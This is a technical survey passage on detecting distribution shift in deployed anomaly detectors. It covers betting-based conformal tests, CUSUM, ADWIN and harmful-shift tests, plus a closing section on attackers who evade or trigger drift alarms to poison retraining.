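Other bets work better for other kinds of shift. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes nonconform, a software package that runs these tests on anomaly scores. One of its options uses p-values that are low for high scores and multiplies the capital by $\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon - 1}$, which is $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ for ε = 0.5. One very odd connection with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, but five ordinary connections with p-values of 0.5 then cancel the gain. Eleven mildly odd connections in a row, each with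 a p-value of 0.1, take the capital from 1 to over 100. The test therefore responds much more to a lasting change than to one anomaly.

The guarantee depends on how the operator computes the p-values. The formula above adds each new item to the comparison. If the operator instead compares every item with the same calibration sample, any chance error in that sample biases all later p-values in the same direction, and over a long stream this bias can accumulate and raise a false alarm. Hennhöfer and colleagues caution that Ville's bound does not automatically hold for such p-values. The bound also fails when bursts or daily cycles make the order of items informative. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding items in shuffled batches to keep such irrelevant patterns out of the test.

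A conformal test can only detect shifts that affect its score. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a neural network that takes one old and one new item, in random order, and predicts which is newer. If nothing has changed, the network is right half the time. The researchers multiply the capital by 1.46 for a correct prediction and 0.54 for a wrong one, so 13 correct predictions in a row bring it past 100. The method detected gradually worsening camera images from simulated aircraft and a robot up to 11 times as fast as an earlier method. The network needs further training as new data arrive, which may require too much computation for a small device.

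### Lost capital

When nothing changes, the game is fair and the average capital stays at 1, but only because a few gamblers get extremely rich while nearly all the others lose almost everything. Betting on high p-values, as in the table, typically loses about 4.4% of the capital per item. The multiplier is never above 1.5, so a gambler with a capital of 1 needs at least 12 items to reach 100. After 100 items without a change, the gambler typically needs at least 23 more to reach 100, and after 1,000, at least 123.

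The Simple Jumper loses capital more slowly, about 0.4% per item, but in simulations by Vovk and colleagues its median capital after a million quiet items was still only $10^{-1720}$. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the resulting delay can grow in proportion to the quiet period. In one of their examples, the delay after a long quiet period is almost certain to be at least about 9% of the period's length, or 90,000 items after a million.

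Two classical methods avoid this by ignoring old losses. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, asks how much a gambler would have made by starting at the best possible moment:

$$\gamma_n = \max_{i<n} \frac{S_n}{S_i}, \qquad \gamma_n = \frac{S_n}{S_{n-1}}\max(\gamma_{n-1}, 1).$$

The second formula computes the same quantity from its previous value, starting from $\gamma_0 = 0$. Whenever the statistic is below 1, the next bet starts from 1, so a period without a shift can't use up the capital.

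The Shiryaev–Roberts method adds up all the possible starting points instead of choosing the best one:

$$\psi_n = \sum_{i<n} \frac{S_n}{S_i}, \qquad \psi_n = \frac{S_n}{S_{n-1}}(\psi_{n-1} + 1).$$

$\psi_n$ is the total capital that gamblers would hold if a new one joined with a capital of 1 before every item. For the eight scores in the table, CUSUM ends at 4.8 and Shiryaev–Roberts at 25.9.

Here the alarm level controls the average time to a false alarm. After $n$ items, $n$ gamblers have joined, so their combined fortune averages $n$ if nothing changes. A false alarm at level $c$ therefore takes at least $c$ items on average. CUSUM is never above Shiryaev–Roberts, so its average run length is also at least $c$. With Shiryaev–Roberts, an alarm level of 100 would allow a false alarm about every 100 items, so an operator who wants a million items between false alarms has to set the level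 at a million.

Vovk and colleagues simulated this with Shiryaev–Roberts and the Simple Jumper. The average run length was 1.125 million items, but the middle half of the runs lasted between 0.32 and 1.56 million. The guarantee for CUSUM is very conservative. With an alarm level of only 400,000, about 0.8% of simulated runs had a false alarm within the first million items.

Such high alarm levels make both methods slow to detect a shift near the start of a stream, when plain capital still works well. For a planned model lifetime of a million items, Vovk and colleagues calculate that it makes sense to use plain capital with an alarm level of 100 for roughly the first 1,000 items. CUSUM can then replace it, with an alarm level that is $4n$ at item $n$ until item 100,000 and stays at 400,000 after that.

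Restarting the capital doesn't solve every problem. When a gambler spreads money over several bets, the most cautious bet loses least in a quiet period and ends up with nearly all the remaining money. If a shift then favours a bolder bet, that bet has almost nothing to start with. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay can then grow with the square root of the average run length $A$, even with CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts. (The Simple Jumper's regular sharing of money limits this problem.) Their remedy gives each new gambler a fresh, equal spread of bets. With a score learned from the data, the delay is then about

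$$\frac{\ln A}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{old})}$$

when the average run length is large and the shift comes late, and they prove that no test can do better in this setting. If normally distributed scores rise by 0.1 standard deviations, the divergence is 0.005. The formula then gives a delay of about 1,800 items for an average run length of 10,000, and 2,800 for a million. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer lengthens the delay by only half.

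### White wines, then red

Vovk and colleagues tested the three procedures on Wine Quality, a dataset of chemical measurements and quality ratings for Portuguese wines. They trained a model to predict the ratings of 1,000 white wines, ran the test on 1,000 other white wines, and then switched to 1,000 red wines. They repeated this 1,000 times and counted how many red wines it took to raise an alarm. The alarm levels were 100 for plain capital (the "Ville procedure"), 10,000 for CUSUM and 1,000,000 for Shiryaev–Roberts. The table gives median delays for five of the scores.

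| Score | Needs ratings | Ville | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to the nearest training wine | No | 29 | 29 | 27 |
| Signed error of a neural network | Yes | 55 | 55 | 51 |
| Signed error of a random forest | Yes | 70 | 68 | 64 |
| Absolute error of a random forest | Yes | 222 | 221 | 203 |
| Absolute error of a support vector model | Yes | 720 | 721 | 562 |

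The choice of score mattered far more than the choice of procedure. With absolute support vector errors, at least a quarter of the runs raised no alarm within the 1,000 red wines. Absolute errors probably did badly because a model trained on white wines tends to err in one direction on red ones, and dropping the sign hides this.

The three procedures performed alike because the quiet period was short. After 1,000 white wines, the Simple Jumper typically has about 2% of its capital left and must multiply it about 5,000-fold to reach 100, while the CUSUM statistic must grow at most 10,000-fold from 1. After 10,000 white wines, the Simple Jumper would have to multiply its capital by about $10^{19}$, so the Ville procedure would be much slower than CUSUM.

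The fastest score is also the most practical for an anomaly detector because it needs no labels. But it would detect a change in the wines' chemistry even if the model still predicted their ratings well, so an operator who cares only about errors might prefer a slower score that doesn't respond to such a change.

### E-detectors

Conformal tests react to any departure from exchangeability that affects the score. An operator may want to say in advance what counts as normal, for instance that the detector flags at most 1% of normal connections. The framework of Shin and colleagues allows this. An e-detector is a running statistic $M_n$, never negative, that satisfies

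$$\mathbb{E}_P[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}_P[\tau]$$

for every rule $\tau$ for when to stop and every distribution $P$ that counts as normal. Suppose the rule is to stop when $M_n$ reaches $A$. The left side is then at least $A$, so the average run length on the right is too. This proof needs no approximation for large samples and no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

One e-detector for the share of flagged connections compares a rate of 3% with the allowed 1%. Each flagged connection gives a multiplier of 3, and each unflagged one gives 0.97/0.99, or 0.98. The operator uses these multipliers in place of $S_n/S_{n-1}$ in the Shiryaev–Roberts formula. On a network with a million normal connections a day, an alarm level of a million allows about one false alarm a day, and a level of a billion allows one every 1,000 days. If the rate of flags rises to 3%, the alarm takes roughly 1,050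 connections at a level of a million and 1,570 at a level of a billion. The longer delay is just over two minutes of traffic. The limit on false alarms is guaranteed only if the chance of a flag stays at or below 1% regardless of what came before, so it would not hold if similar connections arrived in bursts.

Shin and colleagues illustrate the method with the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They treated an average points difference of −1 or less as the old state and tested for a rise above +1, assuming only that no game ends with a difference of more than 80 points. With the average run length set to at least 1,000 games, the test raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

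The drawback is that somebody has to define the old and new states so that they don't overlap. The 2026 extension by Saha and Ramdas removes this requirement. For every distribution $R$ in a broad class, it computes the evidence that the stream did not come from $R$ throughout, then takes the smallest value:

$$D_t = \inf_R \sum_{s=1}^{t} M^R_{s:t}.$$

Here $M^R_{s:t}$ is the capital of a gambler who started at item $s$ and bet against $R$. The test raises an alarm only when no single distribution fits the whole stream. If nothing has changed, the true distribution is one of the candidates, so the smallest value can't exceed the evidence against the true distribution. An alarm level of $A$ therefore again guarantees an average run length of at least $A$. The same statistic can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm if later gamblers start with less and less money and their starting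 money totals at most 1. The added detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift.

Saha and Ramdas develop versions of the method for averages of bounded scores and for some dependent data. The method still needs enough data from before the shift, because if the shift comes almost immediately, the new distribution alone fits nearly the whole stream.

### DDM, ADWIN and Page–Hinkley

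Most software for data streams offers older methods with weaker guarantees or none. The three best known are DDM (drift detection method), ADWIN (adaptive windowing) and the Page–Hinkley test.

| Method | What it monitors | Needs labels | Guarantee against false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDM | A classifier's error rate | Yes | None |
| ADWIN | The average of any numeric stream | Only if it monitors errors | At most δ at each step |
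| Page–Hinkley | Accumulated deviations of any numeric stream from its average | Only if it monitors errors | None built in; the user can calibrate it on unchanged data |

DDM tracks the error rate so far, $p_i$, and its standard deviation, $s_i$, and stores the lowest values. According to the scikit-multiflow documentation page *skmultiflow.drift detection.DDM*, it gives a warning when $p_i + s_i$ reaches $p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$ and an alarm at $p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$. The alarm threshold is less strict than it sounds, because DDM checks after every item and compares the current error rate with a past minimum that may have been low by chance. *What Changed?* (2026) reports false alarms on unchanged streams at every DDM setting it tested. DDM also suits anomaly detection badly, because analysts usually check only flagged items, so the attacks that the detector misses never enter the error rate.

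ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, adjusts its window length automatically. It keeps recent values as long as their average seems constant. When it can split the window into an older and a newer part whose averages differ by more than a threshold, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. It can monitor anomaly scores as easily as errors. According to Bifet's slides on Speaker Deck, the probability of a false alarm is guaranteed to be at most δ at each step if the average has not changed.

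That limit applies to each step, so the chance of a false alarm within $m$ steps is at most $m\delta$. With δ = 0.2%, a common default, this bound reaches 100% after 500 steps, and the guaranteed average run length is only about 250 steps. ADWIN's actual average run length is usually much longer. Its detection delay grows with the inverse square of the change in the average, according to *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026), just as the window size needed for a single test does. Implementations that check only every 32 items add about 16 items to the delay on average.

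The Page–Hinkley test is a form of CUSUM that adds up deviations instead of multiplying bets. To detect a rise, it computes

$$m_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x}_i - \delta)$$

and raises an alarm when $m_n$ exceeds its lowest earlier value by $\lambda$. Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the average so far, and $\delta$ is a tolerance that keeps small fluctuations from accumulating. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a study of wireless networks, applied a two-sided version to standardised averages of 100 measurements. It chose δ = 0.3 and λ = 10 using 20 recordings without a shift, so that the test raised no more false alarms than the study's own detector. With these settings, a lasting rise of one standard deviation adds 0.7 per block and takes about 15 blocks to trigger an alarm.

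Calibrating a test this way can leave it with no power to detect shifts. When *What Changed?* set Page–Hinkley to give no false alarms on its unchanged streams, the test missed every shift in SEA, a standard artificial data stream. ADWIN missed 60% of them.

### How benchmarks count alarms

Comparing such methods requires rules for scoring alarms. Two benchmarks with such rules are *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026). Both count an alarm as correct only if it falls within a set window after a known shift, but they score repeated alarms differently. Suppose a shift occurs at item 10,000, the window lasts 1,000 items, and a method raises four alarms. The two benchmarks would count them as follows.

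| Alarm at item | Iovine and colleagues | Cerqueira and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9,000 | False | False |
| 10,300 | True | True |
| 10,600 | Repeated, not counted | True |
| 11,500 | False | False |

Two thirds of the counted alarms are false under one scheme and half under the other. Cerqueira and colleagues also report "episode recall", which counts several alarms in one window as a single detection. Both schemes treat the late alarm as false, even though a real shift may have caused it. If it had been the only alarm, they would have penalised the method for both a missed shift and a false alarm.

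Different methods did well in the two benchmarks. Cerqueira and colleagues inserted shifts into seven real datasets and compared 14 methods. For each dataset, they tuned the methods on the other six. The best were SEED, which compares short-term and long-term statistics, and STEPD, which compares recent with earlier accuracy. Page–Hinkley was among the worst, with an average rank between 9.7 and 13.1 depending on the kind of shift. Iovine and colleagues ran ten methods with default settings on 16 datasets. Page–Hinkley and DDM were slow but had competitive overall scores because they raised few false alarms. ADWIN detected the most shifts and was among the fastest, but raised more false alarms.

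Tuning may explain part of the disagreement, and so may the classifier whose errors the methods monitor. On one artificial stream, Iovine and colleagues found that DDM went 238,456 items between false alarms when it monitored a naive Bayes classifier, and 1,408 when it monitored a decision tree. A ranking of shift tests therefore partly reflects how well each test suits the classifier used.

Neither ranking transfers safely to an anomaly detector trained on normal data, because nearly all the methods monitored classification errors and received every label immediately. Cerqueira and colleagues also shuffled their datasets before inserting shifts, which removed the bursts and cycles that cause many false alarms in practice.

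### Why accuracy is a poor yardstick

Real data seldom come with known shift times, so many studies evaluate a shift test by retraining a classifier at every alarm and measuring the classifier's accuracy. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, cites a 2017 result by Bifet that undermines this approach, in which retraining at fixed intervals gave better accuracy than every shift test in the comparison. A test that constantly raises false alarms can achieve the highest accuracy because each alarm triggers retraining.

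Komorniczak compared accuracy with the quality of alarms, using a simulated test that raised alarms at random. In 500 artificial streams with between 3 and 25 shifts, higher accuracy was associated with fewer missed shifts, but also with more false alarms and with alarms further from the nearest shift. In streams from two other generators, shifts barely affected accuracy, so it was almost useless for judging the alarms. Real tests don't raise alarms at random, so these relationships could be stronger or weaker for them.

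Komorniczak recommends measures that compare the times of alarms with the times of shifts. One is the average distance from each alarm to the nearest shift, which is 850 items in the four-alarm example. Another is the average distance from each shift to the nearest alarm, which is 300 items in the same example. A method that raises alarms constantly does well on the second measure but badly on the first.

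Accuracy measures the whole update loop, which may matter more to an operator than the test does. But a fair comparison on accuracy should include a fixed retraining schedule with the same number of updates.

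## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones and from attacks

A shift test can be right that the data have changed and still give the operator no reason to update the model. The operator needs to know whether the change is a harmful shift, one that raises the model's error by more than a chosen tolerance. With $R$ for the expected error, or risk, and $\varepsilon$ for the tolerance, a shift is harmful if

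$$R_{\text{new}} > R_{\text{old}} + \varepsilon.$$

### Why input tests can't measure harm

Suppose a detector makes mistakes on 2% of web connections and 2% of file transfers. If file transfers go from 20% to 80% of traffic, any reasonable test on the type of service will detect the shift, but the detector's overall error rate will still be 2%.

In the earlier example of a ban on file sharing, suppose file sharing makes up 5% of traffic, the detector rightly flagged none of it before the ban, and everybody ignores the ban. Each file-sharing connection is now a violation that the detector misses, so its error rises from 2% to 7%, even though the distribution of the records stays the same.

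Large harmless shifts also occur in real data. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested a model for tabular data on the Adult Income census dataset, with men as the old data and women as the new. The inputs changed substantially, yet accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the simpler example of a shift in a feature that is pure noise, which changes the data but shouldn't lower the model's performance.

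A test without labels computes its statistic from the inputs alone. If a concept change doesn't alter the distribution of the inputs, it doesn't alter the distribution of the statistic either, and the chance of an alarm is the same as if nothing had happened. At α = 5%, that chance is at most 5%, however much data the test uses. Testing anomaly scores or predicted classes doesn't help, because the model computes them from the inputs too.

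Cobb and Van Looveren call it a strong assumption that the inputs stay exactly the same when the labels change. Some users would probably obey the ban, and a test could then detect the fall in file sharing. But the size of that fall is a misleading measure of harm. The ban adds no errors if everybody obeys, which is when the input shift is largest, and adds 5 points of error if nobody obeys, which is when the inputs don't shift at all. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also notes that measures of input shift correlate only weakly with lost performance. To detect harm, an operator needs either some labels or an assumption that connects the inputs to the errors.

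### Testing the error directly

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test for a rise in error as labels arrive.

1. Use older labelled data, which the model did not train on, to compute an upper bound $U$ on the past error. The bound is wrong with probability at most $\delta_S$.
2. After each new label, compute a lower bound $L_t$ on the current error. The probability that this bound is ever wrong, at any time, is at most $\delta_T$.
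3. Raise an alarm when $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

If the shift is harmless, the method can raise an alarm only if one of the bounds is wrong. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$, however often the operator checks. The proof assumes independent items and a loss with a known maximum, but nothing about the kind of shift.

Suppose the model made 45 mistakes on 1,000 older connections. Its observed error is 4.5%, and an exact binomial calculation with $\delta_S$ = 2.5% gives an upper bound of 6%. With a tolerance of 3 percentage points, the alarm level is 9%. The model's error then rises to 15%, and new labels arrive as follows.

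| New labels | Mistakes | Lower bound on current error | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 6 | 4.1% | No |
| 100 | 15 | 7.1% | No |
| 160 | 24 | 8.4% | No |
| 200 | 30 | Just over 9% | Yes |

These lower bounds come from the betting argument used for continuous tests. For each possible error rate below 15%, a gambler bets that the true rate is 15%, and the bound excludes the lower rate once the gambler's capital reaches $1/\delta_T$ = 40, for $\delta_T$ = 2.5%. A practical method would need somewhat more labels because it would not know the true rate in advance, as these bets do. Even with bets that use the true rate, detecting a rise to 12% would take over 700 labels, and detecting a rise to 10% would take over 6,000.

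The test can also miss harmful shifts because the old error rate is uncertain. If the true old error was 4.5%, a rise to 8% exceeds the tolerance but stays below the alarm level. With 10,000 older labels and the same observed error, the upper bound on the old error would be 4.9% and the alarm level 7.9%.

For an anomaly detector, the overall error rate is often the wrong thing to test. Suppose 1 connection in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector goes from missing 20% of attacks to missing all of them. The overall error rate rises by only 0.08 percentage points, far below a tolerance of 3 points. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow different weights for mistakes on different classes, so an operator could count a missed attack as 100 ordinary mistakes. The bounds then widen, because a few labels can change the average a lot.

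### Experiments with harmful and harmless shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas first simulated label shift with two overlapping classes. The rarer class made up 25% of the old data, and the best possible classifier for those data was wrong 12.7% of the time. That classifier's error rises to 26% if the class grows to 75% of the data and falls to 8.7% if it shrinks to 10%. They set a tolerance of 5 percentage points and drew up to 2,000 new items, repeating this 250 times for each class share. Bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses detected harmful shifts sooner than bounds that don't.

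They also trained a small neural network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on altered ones, with a tolerance of 10 points. Only displacement consistently triggered an alarm, although motion blur and zigzag lines are also visible to a person and displacement is arguably the mildest of the three. They then monitored a model that outputs a set of possible labels, using photographs with three levels of artificial fog. With a tolerance of 5 points in how often the set left out the correct label, only the thickest fog consistently triggered an alarm.

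For comparison, they ran conformal test martingales on slow label shifts in the simulated data. The second class grew from 10% to 45% in one stream, which they counted as harmless, and from 50% to 85% in another, which was harmful. The martingales behaved much the same in both, even though their score was based on the true labels. A martingale doesn't measure how far the error has risen above its old level.

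When the distribution keeps changing, the sequential test tracks the running risk, which is the average expected error since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can hide a recent failure. If the error is 4.5% for 10,000 labelled items and then jumps to 15%, the running average takes another 7,500 items to reach 9%. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore also describe a version that starts a new test at every item and raises an alarm when any of these tests does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, the average run length before a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$, but the chance of ever raising a false alarm is no longer bounded.

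### Late labels and selective labels

The method can process labels in delayed batches, but the delay adds to the time before an alarm. If it takes 30 days to confirm whether a payment was fraudulent, the operator learns about today's errors at least 30 days late.

If the delay before a label arrives depends on what the label is, the estimated error is also biased. Customers may report fraud within days, while a bank may treat a payment as legitimate only after two months without a complaint. The first labels to arrive would then be mostly fraud, including fraud the detector missed, and the estimated error would be too high. Waiting until all the labels for a given day's payments have arrived avoids this bias.

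Selective labelling, where analysts check only the connections that the detector flags, can prevent a test from detecting a rise in missed attacks. Suppose that out of 10,000 connections a day, a detector flags 100, including 20 attacks, and misses another 5 attacks. If a new technique raises missed attacks from 5 to 500, the analysts still see 80 false positives and 20 attacks, so a test on their labels raises no alarm.

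The operator can fix this by also labelling a random 1% of the unflagged connections and counting each of them 100 times. The sample would contain about 5 of the 500 missed attacks. The weighted count would be right on average but noisy, because a single mistake in the sample counts as 100.

When labels are scarce, a model can also predict them. Prediction-powered methods combine many predicted labels with a few true ones, which correct the bias in the predictions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this idea to the running risk while still limiting false alarms.

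### When to buy labels

Expert labels are needed even when the inputs look normal, because the error can rise without a visible change in the inputs. *MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) proposes requesting labels more often when the inputs look unusual, while still requesting some at other times.

MLDemon measures how much the inputs have changed, for example with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the model's confidence, and ranks each measurement against all earlier ones. A high rank shortens the interval between labels. The label budget sets the shortest interval, and the tolerated monitoring error sets the longest.

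The longest interval follows from a simple trade-off. The policy estimates accuracy from the last $n$ labels. If they are $k$ items apart, they stretch over $nk$ items, so their average reflects the model's accuracy about $nk/2$ items ago. Ginart and colleagues assume that the distribution changes by at most Δ per item, so this lag adds an error of at most $nk\Delta/2$. Adding the sampling error and requiring the total to stay below a margin $\ell$ gives

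$$k_{\max} = \frac{\ell - \sqrt{\ln(2/\varepsilon)/(2n)}}{n\Delta/2},$$

where ε is the tolerated monitoring error. If the operator only needs to know whether accuracy is above some minimum, $\ell$ can be as large as the distance between the estimated accuracy and that minimum. With $n$ = 1,000, ε = 5% and Δ = one in a million, a model 10 points above its minimum needs a label for every 114th item. A model 5 points above it needs one for every 14th.

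Ginart and colleagues compared MLDemon with labelling at fixed intervals and with "request-and-reverify", which requests labels only when the inputs change enough. They tested how efficiently each policy used labels on eight data streams, including an email inbox, Australian weather records, and face images in which masks became more common. Using three measures of monitoring error for each stream gave 24 comparisons. MLDemon did best in 19, and in the other five its score was at most 22% worse than the best. Request-and-reverify did best in three, but in one its score was more than three times as bad as MLDemon's.

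The worst-case theory supports the same preference. As Δ approaches zero, the combined loss from labeling and monitoring error also approaches zero for MLDemon and fixed intervals, but not for request-and-reverify. Fixed intervals are therefore a reasonable choice for an operator who doesn't trust the input signal.

MLDemon's theory covers gradual change, and its policy assumes that experts answer immediately and correctly. Rare anomalies are also a problem. If 1 connection in 1,000 is an attack, the last 1,000 labels will contain about one attack, which is too few to estimate how many the detector misses.

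### Estimating harm without new labels

If labels arrive too late or never, a second model can try to predict where the first one makes mistakes. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train an error estimator on older labelled data and use it to select new items that probably have high errors. They monitor the share of new items selected rather than the estimated size of each error, because a poor estimator may still rank items usefully.

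Suppose 10 out of 100 older items had high errors. The estimator selects 8 of the 100, 7 correctly and 1 wrongly. In production, it selects 20 out of 100 new items. If at most 1 of those is still wrong, at least 19 of the new items have high errors. The method subtracts margins for sampling error and raises an alarm if the resulting rate is still clearly above the old one.

The calculation depends on wrongly selected items not becoming more common. With $S = 1$ for a selected item, $E$ for its true error and $q$ for the level that counts as high, the assumption is

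$$P_{\text{new}}(S=1,\ E \le q) \le P_{\text{old}}(S=1,\ E \le q),$$

where the left side is an average over the production data so far. It fails if, for example, remote logins become common and the error estimator distrusts them but the main model handles them well. The method would then raise a false alarm. It would also miss the file-sharing ban, because the estimator sees the same inputs and selects the same share.

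Amoukou and colleagues generated 7,273 shifts by leaving parts of four tabular datasets out of training and reintroducing them later. Their method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The comparison is not quite fair, because each method had its own definition of harm. Under the new method's definition, 2,971 of the shifts were harmful, compared with 1,218 under the definition used for averaging. When harmful shifts are more common, a smaller share of alarms will be false even if the test is no better.

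On US census data, with models trained in one state and applied to other states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. An alarm was therefore good evidence of harm, but the method missed so many harmful shifts that the absence of an alarm was weak evidence of safety.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, which uses disagreement between models as a sign of deterioration. Its guarantee relies on assumptions about how the data change, which differ from those in earlier work.

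### WATCH

Another approach is to discount the part of a shift that comes from the inputs and test what remains. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this with two conformal test martingales. The main one compares predictions with true labels, so the full method needs labels. The other uses only the inputs.

When the input martingale detects a change, WATCH trains a classifier to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become. It then weights the older items to match, so if night-time connections are now three times as common, each older one counts three times in the p-value calculation. The main martingale tests whether the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged and the weights are accurate. Together, the results from the two martingales suggest what caused the change.

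| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, which the weights can handle |
| Change | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for the weights |
| No change | Alarm | Concept change |

These diagnoses can be wrong. If the inputs and their correct labels change together, both martingales may react, which the table lists as a change in the inputs alone.

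An ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm on medical spending data with a harmless covariate shift after item 500, but WATCH did not. On photographs that became brighter, WATCH raised an alarm only at the strongest of three shifts, when 30% of the images were still unaltered.

Prinster and colleagues also measured delays after concept changes in three datasets. With a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the main martingale took 116, 190 and 173 items on average, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk test took 537, 603 and 803. Most of this advantage disappeared when both methods instead had an average run length of at least 20,000. The delays were then 102, 156 and 143 items for the martingale and 111, 154 and 193 for the risk test. The risk test also has a harder task, because it must detect that the error has risen above its old level, while the martingale only has to detect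 that the data no longer fit its assumptions.

The paper's main theorem requires that new items can depend on which items came before but not on their order. Earlier versions omitted this condition, but the correction doesn't affect the covariate-shift test or the experiments.

### When the shift is an attack

Suppose an attack raises anomalies from 2% to 20% of a window of 1,000 connections. If attacks score higher than nearly all normal connections, the gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of scores is about 18 percentage points. With two windows of this size, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm when the gap exceeds 6.1 points, so it will almost certainly raise one here. The alarm is correct, but retraining on this window could do serious harm by teaching the detector to treat attacks as normal.

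The window contains 200 attacks. Because attacks are often similar to one another, an autoencoder trained on the window may learn to reconstruct them accurately and give them low anomaly scores. Even if the scores stayed the same, resetting the threshold to flag 1% of the window's 1,000 connections would flag only 10, so the detector would catch at most 5% of the attacks. If the same window becomes the new reference for the shift test, later attack traffic will look unchanged, and the next alarm may come when the attack stops.

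A browser update that makes 18% of normal connections look strange could produce the same distribution of scores. An analyst who checks some of the high-scoring connections before training can often tell the two cases apart.

Without an analyst, the simplest safeguard is to train only on items that the current detector classifies as normal. *When Model Meets New Normals* (Kim, Park and Choo, 2024) does this for sensor readings and similar series. But new normal data may score above the threshold, and the update then leaves out the very data the model needs. The method partly avoids this by subtracting a moving average that includes all recent readings, even suspicious ones. A sensor that settles at a new level can then look normal again, but so can one that an attacker holds at a false level. If the average keeps 90% of its old value at each step, it absorbs 65% of a lasting change in ten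 steps.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Normality Distribution Shift in Dynamic Graphs*, try to subtract the effect of the anomalies instead. Their method, WhENDS, works on networks of changing connections, such as contacts between users. If a share $\pi$ of the connections is anomalous, the overall average of a feature differs from the normal average by

$$\mu_{\text{all}} - \mu_{\text{normal}} = \pi\,(\mu_{\text{anomalous}} - \mu_{\text{normal}}).$$

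A rise in anomalies from 2% to 20% makes this error ten times as large. WhENDS adds random connections to clean training data, so that they make up 1% to 10% of the total, and trains a neural network to predict the resulting error in the averages and covariances. It also uses the history of normal data to improve its estimates. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions can become less accurate when real anomalies differ from the simulated ones. An attack that makes up 20% of connections would also lie outside the range used in training.

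### Risk-aware adaptation

Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate filter in their 2026 method, RTTAD. During training, an autoencoder learns to reconstruct both the features of normal items and its own compressed representation of them. At test time, it adapts to unlabelled data in rounds.

1. Score all the items, and pick out those that are confidently normal and those that are confidently anomalous. Leave the uncertain ones out.
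2. Update the model to rebuild the supposed normal items better and the supposed anomalies worse.
3. Move the representation of each supposed normal item closer to its three nearest known normal items, and move supposed anomalies away from theirs.
4. Add the supposed normal items to the known ones, and repeat until too few confident items remain.

The main experiments used 15 tabular datasets. To create a normality shift, the researchers clustered the normal items in each dataset, trained only on items from the largest cluster, and put all the other clusters in the test data with the anomalies. The average ROC-AUC was as follows.

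| Version | ROC-AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 84.1% |
| No adaptation at test time | 78.3% |
| Adaptation without the second rebuilding task | 68.0% |
| Adaptation without keeping the old normal patterns | 65.9% |
| Adaptation without the nearest-neighbour step | 64.3% |

Adaptation helped only when all the parts were included. With any one of them missing, the adapted detector did worse by this measure than the detector without adaptation.

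Huang and colleagues checked the filter's labels on four datasets and found many mistakes. On one set of heart-monitoring records, between 74% and 98% of the items labeled normal in each of the first four rounds really were normal. On a set of handwritten digits, at most 7% of the items labeled anomalous were real anomalies, so the update was pushing the model away from normal data. The errors did not grow steadily from round to round, and the full method still beat the unadapted model on the digits. For a security system, however, it is hard to accept a training set in which a quarter of the "normal" items are anomalies. An operator who uses such a method should at least keep the previous model so that a bad update can be reversed.

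### Attackers who know about the test

An attacker may try to avoid an alarm by sending only a few attack connections at a time. Adding 30 to each window of 1,000 changes any distribution of scores by at most about 3 percentage points, which the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test will usually miss. An attacker can also choose traffic that leaves the monitored quantity unchanged, such as connections with ordinary anomaly scores, or replay recorded traffic, as in Gretton and colleagues' example. If the operator retrains on a schedule without filtering, the attack connections enter the training data even though the test never raises an alarm.

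Other attackers may want to trigger alarms. Sending 150 strange but harmless connections in every 1,000 would trigger the test repeatedly, using up computation and analysts' time. If every alarm leads directly to retraining, the attacker gains some control over when the operator collects new training data, and can mix examples of a planned attack into that data.

The experiments with WATCH, MLDemon and RTTAD used natural changes, artificial shifts and ordinary anomalies, but no attackers who adapted to the monitoring. Detection rates may therefore be lower in network security. Random checks by analysts are harder to manipulate than input tests because an attacker can't predict which connections the analysts will examine, and so can't keep the attack out of the sample.

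## Deciding whether an alarm should lead to an update

Updating the detector may be a mistake even after a shift test raises an alarm and analysts confirm that the traffic has changed and is legitimate. Before training a new model, the operator also needs to know whether retraining would be worth the resources it would take, and after training, whether the new model is better than the deployed one.

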